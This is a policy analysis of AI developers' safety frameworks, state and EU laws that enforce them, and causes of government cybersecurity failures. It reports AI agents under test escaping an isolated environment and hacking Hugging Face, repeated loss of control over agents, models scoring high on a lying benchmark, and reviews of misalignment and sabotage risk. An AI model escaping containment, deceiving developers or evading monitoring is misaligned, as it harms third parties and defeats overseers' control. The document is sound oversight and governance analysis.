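Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a document describing a model's tests and limitations, until mid-April. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish such information for important new models. It defended the delay by saying that the release was experimental. But the public was already using the model and needed safety information as much as they would have after a full release.

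On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for harder problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Asked whether it had published any, Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had also carried out further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

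A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update. If so, people used the model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. The inference is plausible, but Google has not confirmed it. If Google did run the further evaluations before the update, it kept its promise to test the model but did not publish the results in time for anyone else to check them.

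xAI's draft framework, published in February 2025 when the Seoul deadline fell, consisted largely of placeholders. The company said it would revise the draft within three months but took about six.

The August version set a numerical limit that outsiders could check, which is rare in these documents. It barred xAI from releasing a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of how often models lie. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks by themselves, as coding models often do. An exemption is also much more convincing if a company writes it into the rule before needing it.

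A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent and was within the limit. The limit is lax, since a model that lies in almost half of the test cases can pass. But its exactness is valuable because anyone who knew the score could see that xAI had exceeded it, whereas the disputes about OpenAI and Google are about what their frameworks mean.

### Kept, delayed, broken and rewritten

In the table, a requirement is "kept" if the company did what its framework required when it was due, and "delayed" if it did so late. It is "broken" if the company did not do what the framework in force required, and "rewritten" if the company removed or loosened it. The table leaves out the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think.

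| Company | Kept | Delayed | Broken | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4; sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6; second risk report | One round of tests, by three days | Three rules on testing | Interval between tests; tests for the next level; insiders; when to stop; staff access to full risk reports |
| OpenAI | Safeguards for ChatGPT agent | – | – | Safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model |
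| Google | – | Model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – |
| xAI | Honesty limit for Grok 4.1 Thinking | Finished framework | Honesty limit for Grok Code Fast 1 | – |
| **Total** | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The totals depend on what the companies disclosed and how finely one divides their promises, so they are not failure rates. Anthropic appears most often in the table partly because it publishes a log of its policy changes and has reported its own lapses. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some of the specified test tasks without updating the policy. It had also left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities and had not established the required safety margin between its tests and the threshold. The company judged that none of this had added much risk, and it extended the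 interval between tests from three months to six.

The sabotage report is a better example of a kept promise. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to assess the risk of sabotage by every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published the assessment for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It made this promise because it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed a threshold for automated research, and doing so required more subjective judgements than the company liked. It still determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic has also achieved two goals from its public safety roadmap, but they are not in the table because the company says its roadmap goals are not hard commitments.

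None of the commitments that companies kept required them to stop a release or a training run. Anthropic found that it could provide ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", and a report is less burdensome than a delay. Of the commitments that companies rewrote, the two that could have been most burdensome were Anthropic's rule on when to stop and OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards whatever its competitors did. Each company changed its commitment before a model triggered it. Companies have also accepted delays voluntarily, as with Mythos and the slower training of 2026, but outsiders cannot rely on this caution because it lasts only as long as the companies' leaders choose it.

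### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Most of this record comes from the companies. METR's October 2026 review is one of the few cases in which outsiders examined in detail a company's judgement of its own models.

Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August and covered its models as of 15 July. Anthropic judged that the models posed a low risk of causing catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour it knew of would probably do little harm and that severe unknown misalignment was very unlikely. It also expected its safeguards to limit much of the remaining harm. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's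 own model, so its review provides little independent assurance.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR assessed whether this argument justified the conclusion. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Reviewers in Britain's GovAssure scheme, by comparison, also examine the evidence behind a department's grades. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or remove any part of it, but did neither. METR changed some wording and details after hearing from the company, but did not change its conclusions.

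METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. It based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. METR considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and was not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

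METR's agreement supports Anthropic's rating for July 2026 but gives little assurance about later models, because the rating depends on limits in the models' capabilities that the company is working to remove. Similarly, an auditor would not say that an agency's controls worked if the agency was safe mainly because attackers were still unskilled. If the safeguards do not improve faster than the models, the same assessment could result in a worse rating within a few reports.

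In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, and that it would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

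The first results under closer access came on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The disagreement matters because Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

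METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore no longer depend only on Anthropic's account, but they have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see.

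## AI safety frameworks required by law: California, New York and the European Union

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law to penalise AI companies for breaking their own safety frameworks. New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union (EU) has put the safety duties themselves into law and lets companies use a code of practice to show that they meet them.

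### California's SB 53

SB 53 places its main duties on "large frontier developers". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Developers that meet the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold have lighter duties.

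A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from the company's internal use of its own models. The Act itself sets no capability threshold or security level. A company must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the Act does not require it to hire any.

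With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or similar crime without human supervision, or evades control.

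A company may change its framework at any time without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Violations include a company failing to follow its own framework, failing to publish or report, and making materially false or misleading statements about compliance, as some defence contractors did with their security scores. A company has a defence against a charge of making a false or misleading statement if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01 per cent of that revenue. Several violations could bring a larger total, but the Act does not specify how to count them. Releasing a model without a required safeguard might count as one violation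 or as one for every day the model is available.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the original version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

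New York's amended RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

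The changes seem to have removed the law's strongest check, a yearly audit by an independent third party with a published report. An earlier summary of the Act, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), describes this audit. California's law has none, and Morrison Foerster's comparison of the amended text finds the two states' frameworks and reports identical. The original would also have let New York's attorney general read companies' safety protocols without redactions. Under the final version, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives the companies' reports instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

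In return, New York gained a new regulator that can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's Office of Emergency Services can do little more than accept federal reporting rules as a substitute for the state's own. If companies write vague frameworks, New York may be able to demand more detail without a new law.

### The European Union's duties and Code of Practice

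The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 imposes special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and does not apply a revenue test. Under Article 55, whether or not they have made any safety commitments, companies must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the equipment they run on from attack.

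The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a framework, implement it and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework must define measurable risk levels, and the company must check at least once a year whether it has followed the framework. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the AI Office that it meets the Act's duties by other adequate means. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

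Under the European system, companies disclose more to the regulator and less to the public. They must give the AI Office their full framework and a safety report on each model, but they have to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral was among the Code's early signatories, although it had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. It could meet the Code's requirements without ever publishing that framework.

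The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million.

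| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Providers of models presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations |
| Public documents | Framework and a report on each model, with redactions | The same | Summaries, where needed |
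| Must follow own framework | Yes | Yes | Only as a signatory of the Code; the Act's own duties bind everyone |
| Who checks | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general for some duties | AI Office |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

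### Washington's attempt to override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so supporters of an override turned to the president. In December, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes the order as part of a continuing dispute over who may govern AI.

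An executive order cannot repeal a state law; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, advised California on how to implement it. The threat may still affect companies' behaviour, because a company that expects Congress to replace the law has less reason to invest in complying with it.

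### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". The company's safety report, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, stated more cautiously that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" threshold but was treating it as if it had, "activating the associated safeguards".

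OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse for a model with high cybersecurity risk. The misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. If so, OpenAI may have broken its framework and therefore SB 53.

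OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the framework requires these extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's safety report.

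OpenAI's reading is sensible as a safety policy, since a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer chances to do harm on its own initiative. It is less convincing as an account of what the company had promised, because OpenAI explained the condition in the report on the first model for which it mattered, rather than in the framework beforehand. In the same report, OpenAI advertises the model's ability to "take on long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". A long task under a user's supervision is not the same as long-range autonomy, but OpenAI itself decides how to distinguish them.

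A court would first have to decide what the clause required. The good-faith defence in SB 53 covers only misleading statements, so an honest misreading would not automatically excuse a breach of the framework. But OpenAI wrote the text and can present evidence of what it meant, whereas the attorney general would have to prove that it meant something else. If the safety report changed what the framework required, rather than explaining it, OpenAI may also have had to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

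Fortune reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public court case over the model has followed.

### Why a vague promise is safer than a precise one

The dispute illustrates a weakness in any law that binds a company to rules it wrote itself. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that fails a named test, while another promises "appropriate" safeguards. If both release the same model and it fails the test, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. The first company took on more legal risk by making the better promise. xAI's numerical limit on lying, for example, would be one of the easiest promises to enforce in court because it is exact.

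SB 53 offers some protection against this, because a company cannot simply delete its framework and must publicly justify weakening it. But the Act requires a company to describe its "approaches" to ten subjects, and a loosely worded approach can satisfy that requirement. In Gallagher's words, companies are "writing the (largely inadequate) standards they're graded against". The EU's Code reduces the problem by requiring measurable risk levels, and Article 55 sets duties that a company cannot loosen by editing its own document.

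If this incentive is strong, companies should have made their frameworks vaguer since Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. In 2026 Anthropic loosened its rules on when to stop, which fits the prediction fairly well, but the company's reasons would have applied without the law. Anthropic and OpenAI had also begun to loosen commitments in spring 2025, before the law existed.

OpenAI's record since then is more mixed. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the framework, this finding required stronger safeguards. A company that cared only about legal risk would have had a strong reason to find that Astra fell just short of the threshold.

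By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs. That is a substantial cost, and OpenAI could have limited the monitoring to cheaper checks. Whether the rewrite supports or contradicts the prediction depends on whether it makes the monitoring a firm requirement.

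OpenAI's framework does not yet include some of the company's newest ideas. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. New methods do need a trial period, but until OpenAI adds these guidelines to its framework, it cannot violate the framework by failing to follow them. A materially false public statement about how it manages catastrophic risk would still violate SB 53.

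The record is therefore consistent with the incentive, but it doesn't show that the law made frameworks vaguer. There are only a few revisions to study, and companies had other reasons for each.

### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a supposedly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents carried out the attack over about two and a half days, and OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face notified it days later.

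OpenAI had no duty to report the hack under SB 53, because the state found that it did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Act defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and another requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A large, unsupervised cyberattack on another company can fall outside all four.

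In August, OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). SB 53 already requires frameworks to address the risks of internal use, including models that evade oversight, so the proposal would mainly close a gap in what companies must report and how closely they must monitor their models. The proposal is narrow, and OpenAI had already promised to do what it describes.

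### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September, and Bonta sued on 16 November.

California's suit against OpenAI depends little on SB 53. The complaint's title cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law, so SB 53 may still play a part. But SB 53 provides only for fines, and Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

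Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies include its published framework, the same conduct could violate SB 53. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has told his office of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and was working constructively with his office.

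Private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalties. Four such groups, including Public Citizen, also relied on the unfair competition law when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies on 12 November (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)).

By early December 2026, no court had imposed a penalty under SB 53, and New York's law was not yet in force. The Commission had held its powers for four months, hardly long enough for an investigation to end in a fine.

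The enforcers also differ in their resources. SB 53 creates no enforcement unit and gives the attorney general no staff for the work. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers under Bonta's name, which would be a small team for supervising an industry. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, mostly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, though it now employs at least one specialist, who helped write the Carnegie report. New York's new office will be part of a department that already supervises banks and insurers, and the state's attorney general will share enforcement, according to Davis Polk. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on other matters, such as promoting AI research.

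### Disclosure with and without verification

Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers argue for laws like SB 53 because AI changes so fast that detailed rules may lock in methods that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. A disclosure law lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards, and requires them to publish evidence that can inform later rules. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since followed it.

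The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports this argument. A small watchdog group could challenge OpenAI within days of the release because it could compare the company's published framework with its published safety report. Without these documents, nobody outside OpenAI would have known to question the release.

But the group could only compare one document with another, not inspect the safeguards or test the model's autonomy. SB 53 doesn't require any official to do so routinely either, and British departments overestimated their own security for years under a similar arrangement. The Carnegie report calls the approach "trust but verify", but acknowledges that California still needs to improve its ability to evaluate and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Two of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, so they are unlikely to have exaggerated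 the law's faults.

Subpoenas are a poor substitute for routine checks, because an investigator who has to argue over each document will learn about a problem long after the model is in use. Bonta's complaint, which is one side's account, alleges that OpenAI answered a subpoena with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

The public will see even less, because the incident reports and internal risk summaries that California receives are exempt from the state's public records law. The first official overview of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and it will be anonymised and aggregated.

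Employees could fill part of the gap, as they do in fraud cases against defence contractors. SB 53 forbids companies to retaliate against staff who report dangers or violations, but late amendments limited its special protections to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The Act preserves California's general whistleblower law for everyone else, so "illusion" overstates the result. Still, an engineer outside the safety team who notices a missing safeguard gets weaker protection than a colleague on the team, and neither would receive a share of the penalty.

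SB 1047, an earlier and stronger bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, would have required yearly outside audits, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53, also by Wiener, was narrower from the start and lost further provisions on safety and liability after industry lobbying. After the Hugging Face hack, Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

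## Which causes explain the failures across the cybersecurity cases

Whether laws like SB 53 will work better than security baselines depends on why the baselines failed. Auditors, officials and contractors have blamed a lack of money and staff, legacy IT, the absence of consequences, unchecked self-assessment, unclear responsibility, rising standards and all-or-nothing scoring. A cause that explains the failures well should be present in most of them and absent, or at least weaker, in the narrow American directives that agencies largely met.

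| | Australian bodies | US agencies | UK departments | US defence contractors | Narrow US directives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 22% at the required level | 8 of 23 large civilian agencies effective | Low maturity in several basic controls | All 10 research contractors reviewed were in violation | 83–99% of the work done on each email and web setting |
| Money and staff | Common complaint, though most had funded some work | A factor at 19 of 24 agencies | One in three security posts vacant or temporary | High costs for small companies | Mostly staff time, with some central help |
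| Legacy IT | A barrier for 59% | Not in GAO's survey | Left out of the reviews | Little evidence | Delayed some agencies |
| Consequence of failure | Weak, and agencies unnamed | Published ratings | No penalty named | Lawsuits, but few | Frequent follow-up, no penalty for late fixes |
| Who checks | Mostly the bodies themselves | Inspectors general, yearly | Departments alone until 2023 | Mostly the companies themselves | Often CISA, by scanning |
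| Responsibility | Clear for implementing, weak for checking | Unclear at 12 of 24 agencies | Some departments unsure who led | Clear in contracts, but buyers did not check | One agency followed up |
| Standard | Rose in 2023 | New subjects added | Replaced in 2023 | Same 110 requirements | New flaws added to the list |
| Scoring | Weakest strategy decides | Most common level, later an average | Separate outcomes | Points lost for each gap | Share of tasks done |

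### Money, staff and old systems

Shortages of money or staff appear in all four failures, and the evidence is strongest for Britain. The National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* calls skills gaps the biggest risk to building resilience. In several departments, more than half of the posts in cybersecurity teams were vacant in 2023–24. A team that short of staff will struggle with the routine work a baseline requires, whatever its managers think of security. American agencies did much better on the requirement for software that detects attacks after CISA bought licences for those that needed them, which suggests that money matters too.

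But many of the failures would have cost little to avoid. A working group in Australia's parliamentary department did not meet for a year, and some American contractors did not require strong passwords. Budgets also reflect priorities, as when British departments moved security money to other work.

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) explains why such choices are common in the public sector. A company can often pass the cost of a regulation on to its customers, whereas a public manager has to win political support for higher spending. The paper therefore treats an agency's lack of capacity partly as a result of how hard it is to obtain resources, rather than as a fixed trait. An agency may be right that it had no money for security, but that shortage still reflects a decision about what to fund.

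Legacy IT makes the shortage worse. The British government estimated that nearly half of its £4.7 billion IT spending in 2019 went on keeping old systems running, according to the National Audit Office. Old systems are also a security risk. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of research on which security measures work, cites the insurer Coalition's finding that organisations using software no longer supported by its maker were 3.69 times more likely to make a cyber insurance claim.

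Legacy systems cause part of the implementation gap, but replacing them all would not close it. British reviewers found basic security gaps without looking at legacy systems, and some Australian bodies failed without reporting legacy systems as a barrier. Legacy systems are also partly a symptom, since Australian bodies often keep them for lack of dedicated funding.

### What happens after a failure

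Penalties evidently do little if nobody looks for violations, and regular follow-up can work without them. Defence contractors faced triple damages under the False Claims Act, yet auditors found basic controls missing. Agencies got better at patching on time even though CISA did not penalise them for patching late.

Research on this question is better in environmental regulation, where the same American pollution laws bind public and private facilities. In Konisky and Teodoro's simple model, an organisation complies if complying costs less than the expected cost of a violation. They argue that compliance costs public agencies more than private companies, because raising public money is politically difficult, and that violations cost them less. A regulator can threaten to close a company but would struggle to do the same to the US Navy, and a fine on a public agency falls on the same public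 that the regulator serves.

One study compared public and private facilities among about 3,100 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,300 water utilities, taking account of differences such as size and local poverty. *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (Indiana University, 2015) reports that public power plants and hospitals were 9 per cent more likely than private ones to break clean air rules and 20 per cent more likely to commit high-priority violations. Public water utilities were 29 per cent more likely than private ones to break the rules on testing and reporting. Regulators were also 20 per cent less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals than private ones.

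These differences support the theory, but they are small in absolute terms. In a typical year about 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals broke clean air rules in some way, so a 9 per cent increase is about one percentage point. Public ownership alone is therefore unlikely to explain why most Australian bodies miss their security baseline.

The economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson tracked 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities regulated under the Clean Water Act from 1997 to 2016. After an enforcement action, government facilities committed measurably fewer violations, while private ones showed no significant change, according to the Institute for Policy & Social Research's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*. Municipal sewage plants also faced enforcement more often than private facilities, so regulators are not always lenient with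 public bodies.

The two studies are compatible, because a public body can break rules slightly more often and still respond to enforcement. Neither study concerns cybersecurity, and regulators can measure pollution in a river more easily than they can tell whether an agency reads its logs. But Earnhart and Jacobson provide good evidence that public bodies are not immune to enforcement.

Audits without enforcement seem to have a weaker effect. Inspectors general evaluated American agencies every year between 2021 and 2023, and average scores rose on 18 of the 20 core measures over that period, according to CIGIE. Officials at all 24 large agencies also told GAO that the law requiring these evaluations had helped, 14 to a great extent and ten to a moderate extent. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because there is no comparison group of agencies without audits and officials may hesitate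 to criticize their own security law. The Australian National Audit Office still reported "ongoing low levels of cyber resilience" after a series of audits, along with weaknesses in the arrangements for ensuring compliance.

### Unchecked reports and policies on paper

Self-assessment mainly hides the gap between required and actual security. British departments overrated their own security, as did defence contractors such as MORSECORP. But large American agencies have outside evaluations every year and most still fall short, so outside checks alone don't fix the systems. Self-assessment may still prolong a failure, because a board is unlikely to pay for a control it believes is already in place.

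Governments nevertheless relied on unchecked reports for years. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan offer a possible reason in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, and that these structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. To protect that legitimacy, organisations keep the structures separate from daily activity, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, and rely on "a logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspection.

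This describes the Australian system fairly well. Most bodies have a written cybersecurity strategy but miss the baseline, and in 2021 the bodies in charge of the policy had no process for checking self-assessments. The theory explains less well why most bodies openly reported failing, since an organisation that cared only about appearances would have given itself a better score.

Decoupling also need not be deliberate. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because nobody coordinated the response. Both kinds of decoupling seem to occur in cybersecurity. MORSECORP left its score in place after learning that it was wrong, while British departments may have overrated themselves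 by mistake.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) widened the idea of decoupling to include organisations that follow a policy without achieving its aim, as well as those that have a policy and don't follow it. In most of the failures in the audit record, the organisation didn't follow the policy. But an Australian agency that relied on security questions under the old rule for multi-factor authentication was following the policy without achieving its aim. When ASD tightened the rule, some agencies in that position became non-compliant.

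*Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) is a commentary on Frank Wijen's article about sustainability standards. Wijen argues that uniform rules and strong incentives make organisations comply, but that the same rigidity can prevent them from adapting to local conditions and so from achieving the goal. America's 2021 logging rule may have had this fault, since it made agencies store large amounts of data with no clear use.

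Officials have similar doubts about the American security ratings. Chief information officers at 12 of the 24 large agencies told GAO that the measures do not always accurately show whether a security programme is effective. They have an interest in criticising the measures, but 10 of 23 inspectors general agreed.

### Unclear responsibility

In 2016 the National Audit Office criticised the British government because many organisations had overlapping duties for protecting information. The government merged four of them into the NCSC that October, yet some departments were still unsure who was responsible when the auditors reported again in 2025. In the United States, half of the inspectors general cited unclear roles as a cause, but few called them significant.

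Clear roles are evidently not enough. Each defence contractor knew from its contract that it had to implement the 110 requirements, and Australian agencies knew that the Essential Eight applied to them. But in both cases, nobody properly took on the duty to check whether they complied.

Inspectors blamed weak accountability more often than unclear roles. An agency can have a named security officer whom nobody asks for results, and senior managers may lack the information they need to ask. In 2025, 62 per cent of Australian bodies told their senior executives about at least 80 per cent of their security incidents, down from 72 per cent in 2023 (ASD). By contrast, leaders at the US General Services Administration aim for the highest maturity level, and staff prepare for evaluations with checklists and self-assessments. Inspectors rate that agency highly, although it is also more centralised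 than most, which makes the work easier.

### Whether the audit record is misleading

These explanations assume that the failures are real, but there are three serious reasons to doubt it. Two of the proposed causes, all-or-nothing scoring and rising standards, are among these reasons because they change an organisation's rating without changing its security.

#### Auditors may pick weak organisations

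The Australian audits and the reviews of defence contractors may overstate how common failure is, because auditors chose whom to examine. But inspectors general have to evaluate every agency. CIGIE collected results for 84 to 86 agencies a year between 2020 and 2023, and inspectors rated about 40 per cent of them ineffective. In Australia, nearly all government bodies answered the survey, and most reported missing the baseline.

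How the cases were selected can therefore exaggerate the failure rate, but it did not cause the failures. It does mean that we can't compare failure rates across the cases.

#### A rising standard can make progress look like failure

This did happen in Australia in 2024, when the pass rate fell after ASD raised the standard. In the United States, average scores for identifying risks similarly fell by 4.7 per cent between 2020 and 2023, while scores in the other four areas rose. CIGIE attributes the fall partly to difficulties with supplier security, which the evaluations began to cover in 2021.

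A fixed pass mark can also hide progress. The share of American agencies that inspectors rated effective stayed at about 60 per cent while most of the underlying scores improved. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most of the 23 large civilian agencies said they met their goals for detecting and preventing incidents in 2020, but inspectors rated only seven of them effective. Self-reporting explains some of that difference, but a pass-or-fail rating also doesn't reflect partial success.

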